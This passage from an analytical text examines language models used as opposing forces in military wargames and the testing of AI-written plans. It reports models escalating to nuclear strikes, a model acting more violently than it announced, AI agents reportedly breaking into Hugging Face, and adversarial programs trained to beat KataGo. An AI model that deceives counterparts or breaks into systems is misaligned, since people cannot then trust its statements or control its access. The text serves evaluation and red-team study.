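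It is hard to tell whether a wargame deserves credit for what happens afterward, as the Baltic games show. Murphy mentions them as a possible sign that the Pentagon's renewed interest in wargaming was paying off. In 2017 NATO stationed a multinational battlegroup in each of the three Baltic states, a much smaller force than the seven brigades RAND had proposed. When Russia next launched a major invasion, in 2022, it attacked Ukraine, which was not a NATO member. The battlegroups may have deterred an attack on the Baltic states, NATO membership alone may have been enough, or Moscow may never have intended to attack them. All three explanations fit the same events, so the absence of a Baltic war is almost no evidence for or against the games' conclusions.

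A warning that was heeded is easier to judge when the game identified a measurable cause, such as the shortage of transports in General Grierson's game of 1905. The Admiralty did not need a war to confirm that shortage. In August 1914 the first British divisions crossed the Channel in about two weeks, but this was only partly due to the game, because nine more years of planning had gone into the crossing.

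## Language models as the opposing team

Cancian and colleagues needed people to play China 24 times, and few organisations can find that many players with the time and knowledge to play Red. A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write plans and play a role, can start another game at any hour. Researchers and military institutes have begun to use such models as Red, and sometimes as Blue too. They disagree about what the results show, partly because a staff may want Red to behave like the real adversary, or may only want it to find an attack that would defeat the plan.

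### How a model plays Red

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it retains nothing between requests. Before each turn, a program or a member of the control team therefore has to assemble and send it everything Red should know, including anything from earlier turns.

In the invented blockade, the designers would first tell the model that it leads Red, the blockaded state, and explain what Red wants and how much loss it will accept. They would then describe the situation as Red sees it, including the fuel left in its ports and what its scouts have reported about Blue's ten frigates. They would leave out Blue's orders, which the model, unlike a human player, could not overhear.

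The designers must also decide what Red may do. They can offer a menu of moves, such as attacking a frigate or protesting at the United Nations, or let the model propose any move in its own words. A menu makes runs easier to compare but, like a rigid umpire's table, omits whatever its designers did not foresee. An umpire, a set of rules or a second language model then decides the result of the move, and the program adds it to the record for the next turn.

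In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play both leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, said what it would do, and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and both sides moved at the same time. Each model saw what the other had announced and done over the last five turns. The program kept serious deceptions on record for longer, reducing their weight by about 15 per cent each turn. A formula then gave territory to the side that had chosen the more violent action, in proportion to how much more violent it was.

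### Many runs from one source

Suppose a model playing Red produces the attack involving the shipping agents in 2 per cent of runs. The chance of seeing that attack at least once would be less than 10 per cent in five games and 87 per cent in 100. Running many games is easy with a model, and is therefore a good way to collect ideas that the model produces only rarely.

Running a model many times does not help with ideas that it never produces, because every run has the same blind spots. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, make a similar point about bias. They argue that many runs of one model measure that model precisely, but only a comparison with something outside it can reveal its errors.

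Also, the runs take little human time only if programs play Blue and decide the results as well. If human officers play Blue, a hundred games will take a hundred days of their time.

### Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University, in Virginia, had a language model play Russia against human opponents. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the opponents were fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The model was an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls 4.0, with instructions from the institute.

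The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by warships, near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. NATO had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. In each of the five turns, the countries first stated their priorities and then had half an hour to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though each country could still act alone. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

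The instructions gave each Russian institution a weight, and the Putin regime had the largest. The model had to balance Russia's aims against an escalation penalty, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Each turn, the model had to produce a single national decision, with a short rationale and a one-line view from each institution.

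The model put pressure on NATO in several ways at once. It cut some energy exports, claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone" and sent unmanned underwater vehicles to map weak points in undersea cables. When Norway tried to board the platform, armed Russian coastguard ships blocked the way. Russia also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the Blue players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

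The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia gave qualitative assessments of the model. They recognised its mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited force as Russian, but found its version of Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, and its leader never contacted another leader privately. One specialist noted that Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the model hardly did. The simulated state also carried out orders smoothly, although the real one suffers from corruption, bottlenecks and bad information.

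Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions. The penalty encouraged caution, and the designers described Putin's regime as the most important institution but did not explain how Putin makes decisions. They also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which may explain why the model used aggressive covert operations less than the specialists expected. The restraint in this game is therefore weak evidence of the model's own tendencies and even weaker evidence of Russia's.

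Some participants felt that Russia kept up its pressure whatever NATO did, and the small changes in weight had no visible effect. Ignoring Blue's moves is a more serious fault in a Red team than excessive calm, because it makes the team little better than a list of injects. The response to the boarding shows that the model could react to a particular move, but five turns are too few to tell how often it would.

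The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland, and the gamemaster allowed the offer. It based its safety zone on the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Yet Wolfe praises the model for inventing a legal framework that the allies found awkward to answer. A real government might make a false claim on purpose, and the model's brief rationales did not explain why it chose one move over another. Wolfe wants future models to record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, though a model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate.

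Wolfe concludes that the model forced the kind of difficult choices that a human Red team would have. That is plausible, but no human Red team played the same scenario. A fairer test would give the specialists moves from human and model teams without saying which were which.

### Experts and models in the same game

An earlier experiment did compare models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play out a crisis between the United States and China. They used background data from the first 107 experts to create simulated players. In the game, an American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and the teams had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

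Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of advisers and their discussions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The oldest model was therefore closest to the experts by this measure, but the measure treats every action as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the newer two to fire on Chinese vessels. With only 48 human teams, the study may also have been too small to detect some differences between the models and the experts.

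The simulated discussions were worse than the totals suggest. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the advisers, and instructions describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that asked one of these models for a reckless Red commander might have got one that behaved much as usual.

Developers have since replaced those models, and some of the later ones play quite differently from each other. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 crisis simulations run with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini chose 0.90. The designer's choice of model therefore affects how ruthless Red will be.

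Payne used even newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of violence, but went further than announced 70 per cent of the time in the middle of the range, where nuclear threats begin. A Red team that builds trust and then exploits it is much more useful than advisers who always agree, although Payne invited deception by asking the models for an announcement and an action separately.

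GPT-5.2 also made the familiar mistake of mirror-imaging when it attributed Claude's sudden escalations to poor self-control, although Claude's private notes suggest that they were deliberate. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate of the three models', but it was forecasting other language models. Payne did not compare his models with human players, so his results cannot show whether models match human play more closely than they did in 2024.

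### Why did the models use nuclear weapons?

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of his 21 games, or 20 of them. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, not even a symbolic gesture.

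The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Payne appears to count every action from the first tactical strike upwards, including two that only threaten or prepare an attack on cities. He notes that models made such threats three times before any side had used a weapon.

He ran nine games without a deadline in the scenario and twelve with one. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

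| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, the side with more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and ordered a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". This was sensible within the game, which would end before the strike could have further consequences. Human players also gamble on the last turn, so designers often do better not to tell them which turn is the last.

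Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. He suggests that they lack the fear that restrained leaders in real crises, and that training with human feedback held GPT-5.2 back until defeat was close. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about backing down, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter each other. (The two also credit Payne with the idea that training with human feedback makes models escalate, which is almost the reverse of what he proposes.)

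The training texts are probably not the whole explanation. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that a 2021 study had already linked heavy computer automation in wargames with more frequent nuclear use. Older programs of that kind were not trained on strategists' books.

League and Dawson suspect that the design of the games leads the models to escalate. In their own game, two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute, and the models playing them set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides backed away again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began to use nuclear weapons.

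League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot say which difference from Payne's set-up mattered, the free choice of goals or the free choice of moves. Their last change fixed the goal but left the moves free, and a nuclear war followed, so the fixed goal seems to have been enough to start one in that game. We can't tell from these experiments whether a fixed menu of moves would also lead models that choose their own goals to nuclear war.

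Payne's design also favoured escalation in ways unrelated to the menu. His formula gave territory to the more violent side, and each model could see the results of earlier turns. A threat against cities gained less territory if neither side had yet used a tactical weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action". That statement cannot explain why nuclear use was also nearly universal in games with milder scenarios, but the formula applied to every game.

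The design is not the only cause either, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 mostly held back until it had one. Most likely, a model's tendencies and the game's incentives both matter, and the 95 per cent figure describes these three models under Payne's rules. It doesn't measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, let alone that a government would order one.

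Results vary with the design of the simulation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and decisive victories were rare. All of Payne's games had a winner, but his scoring made a draw almost impossible.

League and Dawson propose to settle the matter by running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the type of moves separately. This would cost little compared with almost any human wargame and provide better evidence than more argument over the existing runs. Because it would cover only one model, they want to repeat the work with others later.

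### Predicting an enemy and finding an attack

Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. They see a wargame as a way to study how people make decisions under pressure, and think it is a mistake to use one to search for a best response, the reply that does a given plan the most harm. League and Dawson answer that people will increasingly make such decisions together with AI systems, so both deserve study.

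Panda and Reddie are right about prediction, which matters when a plan depends on a foreign government backing down. In Payne's games, the opponent backed down after only 4 of the 28 turns that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. That result comes from three AI models, and a planner should not use it to estimate how people in Moscow or Beijing would respond.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model has no grudges or personal preferences and draws on far more information than any expert can recall. The course of a real crisis depends partly on these human weaknesses. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret or follow the rules, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That risk is greater for a model with access to the computers that run the game than for one that only sends its moves to a gamemaster.

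Researchers can test a model's predictions against history. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which a model played the opposing force in 50 historical scenarios, and compares the order of the model's actions with what the real adversary did. But a model may already know what happened. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way would score well on past wars but be of little help in planning for a future one.

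When the aim is to find attacks, a staff wants Red to search for the best response. If a model proposes holding merchant ships at an anchorage, Blue's staff can check the idea without trusting the model, and the idea is worth knowing about even if the real enemy's admirals would never have thought of it. Likewise, the allies in the Arctic game could check whether they had an agreed answer to a false legal claim without deciding whether the model resembled Putin.

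A proposed attack also has to work, and a model can fluently describe one that would fail. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, had an agent based on a language model play a computer wargame against demonstration opponents. Its average win rate ranged from 5 per cent in one scenario to 65 per cent in others. In one scenario, it won every game against one side's demonstration program and none against the other's. Newer models may well do better, but the staff still has to check each attack. If 100 runs yield 40 different attacks and only four would work, the staff has to investigate the other 36 as well, and may give up before finding the good ones. If the model finds no attack, the staff learns much less than it would from a working attack, unless it has already measured how often that model finds flaws deliberately planted in plans.

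Panda and Reddie would let a model assist human Red players by suggesting how the adversary might respond, a role that suits rehearsing a plan well. The model could produce a long list of attacks before the game, and people who know the adversary could choose the ones its government might really try. The players should write down their own ideas first, or the model's list may limit what they look for.

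### Varying Red on purpose

In League and Dawson's games, one sentence about Red's objective made the difference between peaceful outcomes and nuclear war. A sceptic could fairly question the value of such games if their results depend on how someone worded the instructions.

A language model playing the Red team should respond to changes in the meaning of its instructions, but not to changes in wording alone. A government determined to win a border dispute should behave differently from one that isn't, so a Red team that ignored its objective would be useless. But if two instructions mean the same thing and one produces war while the other produces talks, the result is an accident of wording. Designers can check for this by writing each instruction in several equivalent ways. If the outcome changes as much between those versions as between different objectives, they cannot tell what effect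 the objectives had.

Models can also fail to change their play when they should. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, players described as pacifists played much like those described as sociopaths, and the changing weights in the Arctic game made little difference. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the instructions, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 instead fired on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list. A designer therefore cannot assume that giving a model a new description will make it play like a different opponent.

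With those checks, sensitivity to instructions becomes useful, as changed assumptions were in the Taiwan games. The blockade's designers might give Red one of three objectives, such as breaking the blockade, outlasting it or drawing in a neutral power, and combine each with a cautious or reckless leader, one of two languages and one of three models from different companies. That makes 36 versions of Red, or 360 games if each is run ten times. The choice of language may matter more than it seems. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models give answers friendlier to the government of a country with tight control of the press when people write to them in that country's language.

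Such a series would show which of the plan's weaknesses appear against many kinds of opponent and which depend on one. As with the Taiwan games, it could not show how likely each weakness is to appear in reality, because the designers chose the versions. This is also why prompt sensitivity undermines a figure such as Payne's 95 per cent far more than it undermines a list of attacks. Rewording the prompt can make the percentage meaningless, but if it reveals an unguarded supply ship, that gap in the plan exists however the prompt is worded.

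Varied instructions can still produce similar ideas, because models from different companies have learned from many of the same books and websites. The designers can check by counting how many different attacks the 36 versions produce. If nearly all of them send a submarine after the supply ship, the staff should guard the ship and then look for human players with a different background.

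## Testing plans written by AI against simulated opposition

A language model can both write Blue's plan and attack it. It may produce hundreds of courses of action in the time a human planner takes to draft three, and the staff needs to know which would survive an enemy. In their own trials, the armed forces have mostly tested whether AI-written plans are workable, which is easier to judge.

### What AI planners already do

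The US Air Force runs two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers build planning tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then work through simulated problems with and without the tools.

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than any battle manager could read. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest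 Air Force DASH wargame*, the tools also ranked their recommendations. In practice, the ranking would determine which ones anybody looked at.

About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction would have raised the share above 90 per cent. A tool that was right 70 per cent of the time would produce about 90 faulty solutions in every 300. These might be hard to spot. A general on the programme described the errors in this experiment as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

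In September 2025 a third experiment moved on to whole courses of action, for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that judges found 97 per cent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

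Henley does not name the judges or their criteria. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Neither source gives the number of plans or says whether the judges knew which ones AI had written.

Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the battle managers' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the most successful company reworked every spreadsheet and narrative so that its software could read them. The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, whereas the 48 per cent figure appears to be for the people as a group. Ohlund added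 that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

AI tools can quickly turn a well-organised briefing into plans that respect limits on fuel, range and time, and the best of them did so more reliably than people working in a hurry outside their own field. But the judges assessed the plans as written, and neither account describes a Red team that studied the plans and tried to defeat them.

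In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for three planning functions, so that one company's output fed into another's tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. A captain quoted by Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken. The operators also served as "expert evaluators", while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response. The operators were not independent judges, because they had spent a week helping to build the tools, though working this way is good for improving a tool. The next DASH experiment, in July, "focused on game theory", as Ohlund told Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That sounds closer to a contest, but Henley doesn't report what share of the plans were workable or mention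 an opposing team.

At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, officers wrote the plans themselves, and a language model supplied Red's reactions and ruled on the results. On 12 November 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, 32 student officers tested plans for restoring access to contested waters in the Indo-Pacific. Each turn, they entered every unit's task and location in a spreadsheet. The model, which had the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness, returned a report of 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and fuel. The officers checked it for a minute or so, corrected it where necessary and began the next turn.

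Officers using the model completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. Nine seems to be the total for two groups, so each may have played only four or five. In the sixth turn, the model's report showed that a staging base was short of fuel, which the supply planners had not noticed. But the officers had to raise the enemy's lethality because the model underestimated enemy missile salvoes, and earlier versions of the system had favoured Blue too much.

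The model ran hundreds of random trials within each of the nine turns. These trials show how much luck affects the outcome of the same moves, but neither side makes a new decision in them. The staff and students therefore greatly overstate the value of the trials when they argue in their account that the nine turns were worth 900 played by hand.

### Best response and exploitability

A plan can pass every check of fuel, range and timing and still fail against Red's best response, the reply that harms it most. A plan's exploitability is how much worse it does against Red's best response than the best available plan does against Red's best response to that plan.

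Suppose an AI tool offers two plans for the invented blockade. Plan A sends nearly every frigate to search merchant ships, while plan B holds several in reserve. Red has three possible replies, and the table gives each plan's chance of success against each one.

| | Red attacks with patrol boats | Red appeals to neutral governments | Red bunches the merchant ships, then attacks the supply ship | Worst case |
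|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Red never finds the third reply, plan A looks better because its worst case is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for plan B. Once Red finds it, the worst case drops to 0.1 for plan A and 0.5 for plan B. No other available plan has a better worst case than plan B, so plan B's exploitability is zero and plan A's is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Plan B would still fail half the time against a well-prepared enemy.

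Tossing a coin in secret to choose between the plans would not solve Blue's problem. Red would still use the third reply, and Blue's average chance would be 0.3, lower than if it chose plan B outright.

A commander may still prefer plan A if the real enemy is unlikely to think of the third reply. Let *r* be the chance that the enemy uses it, and assume that otherwise the enemy picks the more damaging of the other two. Plan A then succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.7*r* and plan B with probability 0.6 − 0.1*r*. These are equal when *r* is one third. If *r* is higher, the commander should see whether the staff can repair plan A before switching to plan B.

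The calculation is possible only after someone has discovered the third column. A Red team that finds it shows that plan A's guaranteed chance of success is at most 0.1, but failing to find it doesn't set a lower limit on that chance. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly only in small games, and a national strategy has far too many possible replies to list.

### An algorithm that samples Red's replies

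*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, September 2026) describes software that automatically looks for Red's strongest reply, and introduces a small test called COA-Bench. The program writes a Blue plan as a chain of actions, sometimes with a branch, such as scouting first and then deciding whether to strike. It draws several Red plans at random, scores each against Blue's, and keeps the one that scores best for Red.

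The score starts from a quality figure for each side's plan, which rewards effectiveness and subtracts something for cost and risk. If *q* stands for quality, then

Blue's advantage = (*q*(Blue) − *q*(Red) + 2) / 4

so two equally good plans give 0.5. A separate, simplified model of combat losses decides who wins.

Vidra and colleagues ran the program on 50 invented scenarios of five types, including intercepting ships at sea and evacuating civilians. They kept Blue's plan fixed and gave Red more and more draws.

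| Red plans drawn | Blue's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.479 |

Blue won 46 of the 50 scenarios when Red drew one plan in reply and 41 when Red kept the best of eight. Blue's win count was still falling when Red drew 16 plans, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows how many plans Red tried.

A more basic weakness of the formula is that it scores the two plans separately and subtracts one score from the other. The highest-quality Red plan therefore does the most harm to every Blue plan, and Red has no reason to consider what Blue is doing. In the two-plan example, a new Red reply would lower the scores of plans A and B by the same amount and could never reverse their order. The program's "best response" is Red's best general plan, and the fall in Blue's results mostly confirms that the best of eight random draws beats a single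 draw.

Vidra and colleagues also tried to improve Blue's plans. Five software agents with specialities such as intelligence or supply each proposed a plan, and Red drew four replies to each plan. The program took the two highest-scoring plans, added actions meant to counter Red's strongest reply, and chose the best plan overall. Blue's advantage was 0.509, but it again won 41 of the 50 scenarios. The program chose a revised plan in 38 scenarios, yet the pressure from Red's replies fell by only 0.002 on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

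The scoring may explain this odd result. Part of the score rewards features of a sound plan, including risk mitigation, so a revised plan can gain points for containing countermeasures even if they don't stop Red.

Vidra and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. They used no real planners or expert judges, and simple random generators produced the plans. Their software includes a planner based on a language model, but they did not evaluate it. They also found that a setting meant to change how a scenario described the situation had no effect on the plans. A test of its influence had given a result of exactly zero, which a careless staff could have taken as proof that the plans were robust.

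### The losing line in Go

Better evidence comes from the board game Go, where the rules settle every result and anyone can replay a disputed game. KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

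The attacker trained against versions of KataGo that were frozen so that they could not adapt. It started with random moves against early, weak versions and faced stronger ones as it began to win. It could also submit any position to KataGo's network and see which moves the network favoured. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked well only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick and trained a second attacker, which found an unrelated weakness: KataGo could be lured into building a ring of stones and letting the whole ring be captured. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million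 positions before every move.

The attacker played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. Experts could copy its trick without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's record against strong opponents had not revealed the problem, because strong opponents do not normally play this way.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after some further training, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on its old trick. Another attacker found a new weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

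The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. An attacker that had taken no part in the arms race then won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate level of lookahead, despite having used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender.

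As their third defence, Tseng and colleagues gave a Go program a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the weakness comes from training against a single opponent that reasons the same way as the program.

The Go experiments show that even an excellent record against familiar opponents cannot rule out a hidden flaw. An AI planner that has improved by beating the same simulated Red thousands of times could have a similar flaw despite its record. The experiments do not show that a real opponent would find it, because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo, and an enemy has no such access to a secret war plan.

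### Can simulated opposition test such plans?

The best reason to use a simulated Red is still that people can check the attacks it finds, as the officers at the staff college could with the fuel shortage. Many attacks are harder to check. Arithmetic can't show, for example, whether a neutral government would take offence at a blockade. But the staff can ask a specialist on that country about that one decision, which is an easier question than whether the whole plan is sound.

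A simulated Red can also keep up with an AI planner. If a tool writes 300 plans and each needs ten games, a human Red team playing one game a day would need more than eight years. Computers could play all 3,000 games quickly. Experts would then have far more attacks to check, but a staff can limit the work by grouping similar attacks and checking one from each group. The staff should not drop a plan because of an unconfirmed attack, or it may discard its best plan and keep one that survived only because the simulated Red could not interpret it.

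Opponents of simulated testing worry most about shared blind spots. If the same language model writes the plan and plays Red, it may overlook the shipping agents both times.

Wang and colleagues built their attacker with much the same methods as the Go program KataGo, and it still found weaknesses that KataGo had missed. It started with no knowledge of the game and learned by playing, so it had no inherited ideas about sensible moves. A language model told to play Red relies instead on the text it was trained on, as the planner does. A staff could train a Red from scratch, but only inside a simulation, and no simulation of a war is as reliable as the rules of Go. For real plans, it is better to use Red teams with different origins, including people.

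An AI planner may also fit its plan to the test. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans that would each succeed 60 per cent of the time, and plays 20 simulated games with each. There is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one plan will win 17 games or more. The tool would then recommend a plan with an apparent success rate of at least 85 per cent, although it is no better than the others. Choosing the luckiest plan is enough to produce this result, even without cheating or errors in the games. Testing the chosen plan in new games would expose the problem, because it would win an average of 12 out of 20.

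New games will not help if the simulation itself is wrong. The outdated program that cut the effectiveness of Blue's aircraft at night would have rewarded any plan that kept them on the ground after dark. A human planner might notice that this made no sense, but a search for high scores includes no such check. The more plans the tool tried, the more likely it would be to find one that depended on the error. Planners can guard against this by testing the chosen plan in a second simulation, built by other people from other data, and by asking experts which assumption contributes most to its success. If the plan works only under one program's rules, its success is probably an artifact of that program.

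A third worry is that umpires may misjudge plans that nobody has tried before. If an AI tool proposed supplying the blockade with hundreds of small unmanned boats, the umpires would have no experience of such a fleet and no table for it. They might reject the idea because it is strange, or accept it because the written plan is fluent. Expert commentators made the first kind of error in 2016, when they initially took a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol for a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win the game. KataGo made the opposite error when it rated its doomed rings as safe.

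Umpires cannot acquire the missing experience during a game, but the staff can often break an unfamiliar plan into familiar parts. They can send ten of the boats through rough water and count how many arrive. They can calculate how many boats the blockade could lose each day before the frigates ran short of fuel, and then judge whether Red could sink that many. These tests will leave some questions open, such as how crews would behave in the fourth week of depending on machines for fuel. If the plan's success depends on one of those questions, a game cannot show whether it would work, and the staff should say so in the report. A commander may then reasonably choose a less brilliant plan that people know how to judge.

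### A procedure for testing an AI-written plan

The staff should first freeze the plan, including its reserves and the rules for changing course. Otherwise the tool can fix each weakness unnoticed as Red finds it, and nobody will know which version survived. When the staff changes the plan, it should number the new version and repeat the earlier attacks, because a fix can bring back an old weakness. For instance, moving two frigates to guard the supply ship reduces the number of merchant ships that Blue can search.

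Some tools will write new plans during the battle. The staff cannot hold a three-day game about a plan that a DASH tool produced in under a minute, so it has to freeze the software and its data and test a large sample of the tool's plans instead. The Go evidence applies most directly to these tools, because an enemy that bought or stole one could practise against it as often as it liked and look for situations in which it reliably plans badly.

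Next, the staff should have several different kinds of Red team attack the plan without seeing each other's work. One might be a language model from a different company than the planner's, and another a program that learns by playing in a simulation. The staff should decide how much of Blue's plan each team may read, and record the decision.

One Red team should stay out of the process until the end. Nobody who revises the plan should see its attacks beforehand, and the planning tool should never play against it. The separately trained attacker had this role in Tseng and colleagues' arms race, and without it they might have believed that their defence worked. A staff can use a team this way only once. If the team finds an attack and the planners respond, they have started to fit the plan to that opponent too, and the next version needs a new team.

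Human players are too scarce to attack hundreds of plans, so they should concentrate on the one or two that survive the earlier tests. For the blockade, the players need to include a shipping broker as well as naval officers. Players should see the models' attacks only after writing down their own ideas.

People who neither wrote the plan nor proposed the attack should then check whether each attack would work. They can use arithmetic, a field trial, a second simulation or advice from a specialist. Asking the planning model or another copy of it does not count as a check. The checkers should sort the attacks into confirmed, ruled out and undecided. If an undecided attack matters, the staff can play on from both possible outcomes. The log of interventions that protects any game from its sponsor should also record these decisions.

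The staff should report how hard Red searched for attacks. Wang and colleagues did this for Go by reporting the attacker's computing as a share of KataGo's. For a plan, useful details include the number of runs, the models and instructions used, the hours people spent, and how recently a new kind of attack appeared. If the last 50 runs produced four new attacks, the search stopped too soon. The report should also state how many deliberately planted flaws each Red team caught.

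An entry for the blockade might read: "Three AI Red teams read version 4 of the plan in full and made 900 runs against it. They proposed 61 different attacks. Checkers confirmed five, ruled out 48 and could not decide on eight. Version 5 counters the five confirmed attacks. The held-back AI team made 200 runs against version 5 and found nothing new. Six human players found another working attack in three days." From the full entry, a commander can see that the human players found an attack that four AI teams had missed, and that he should pay for another week of their time before paying for more runs. If he had read only that version 5 survived 200 simulated attacks, he would probably have approved it.
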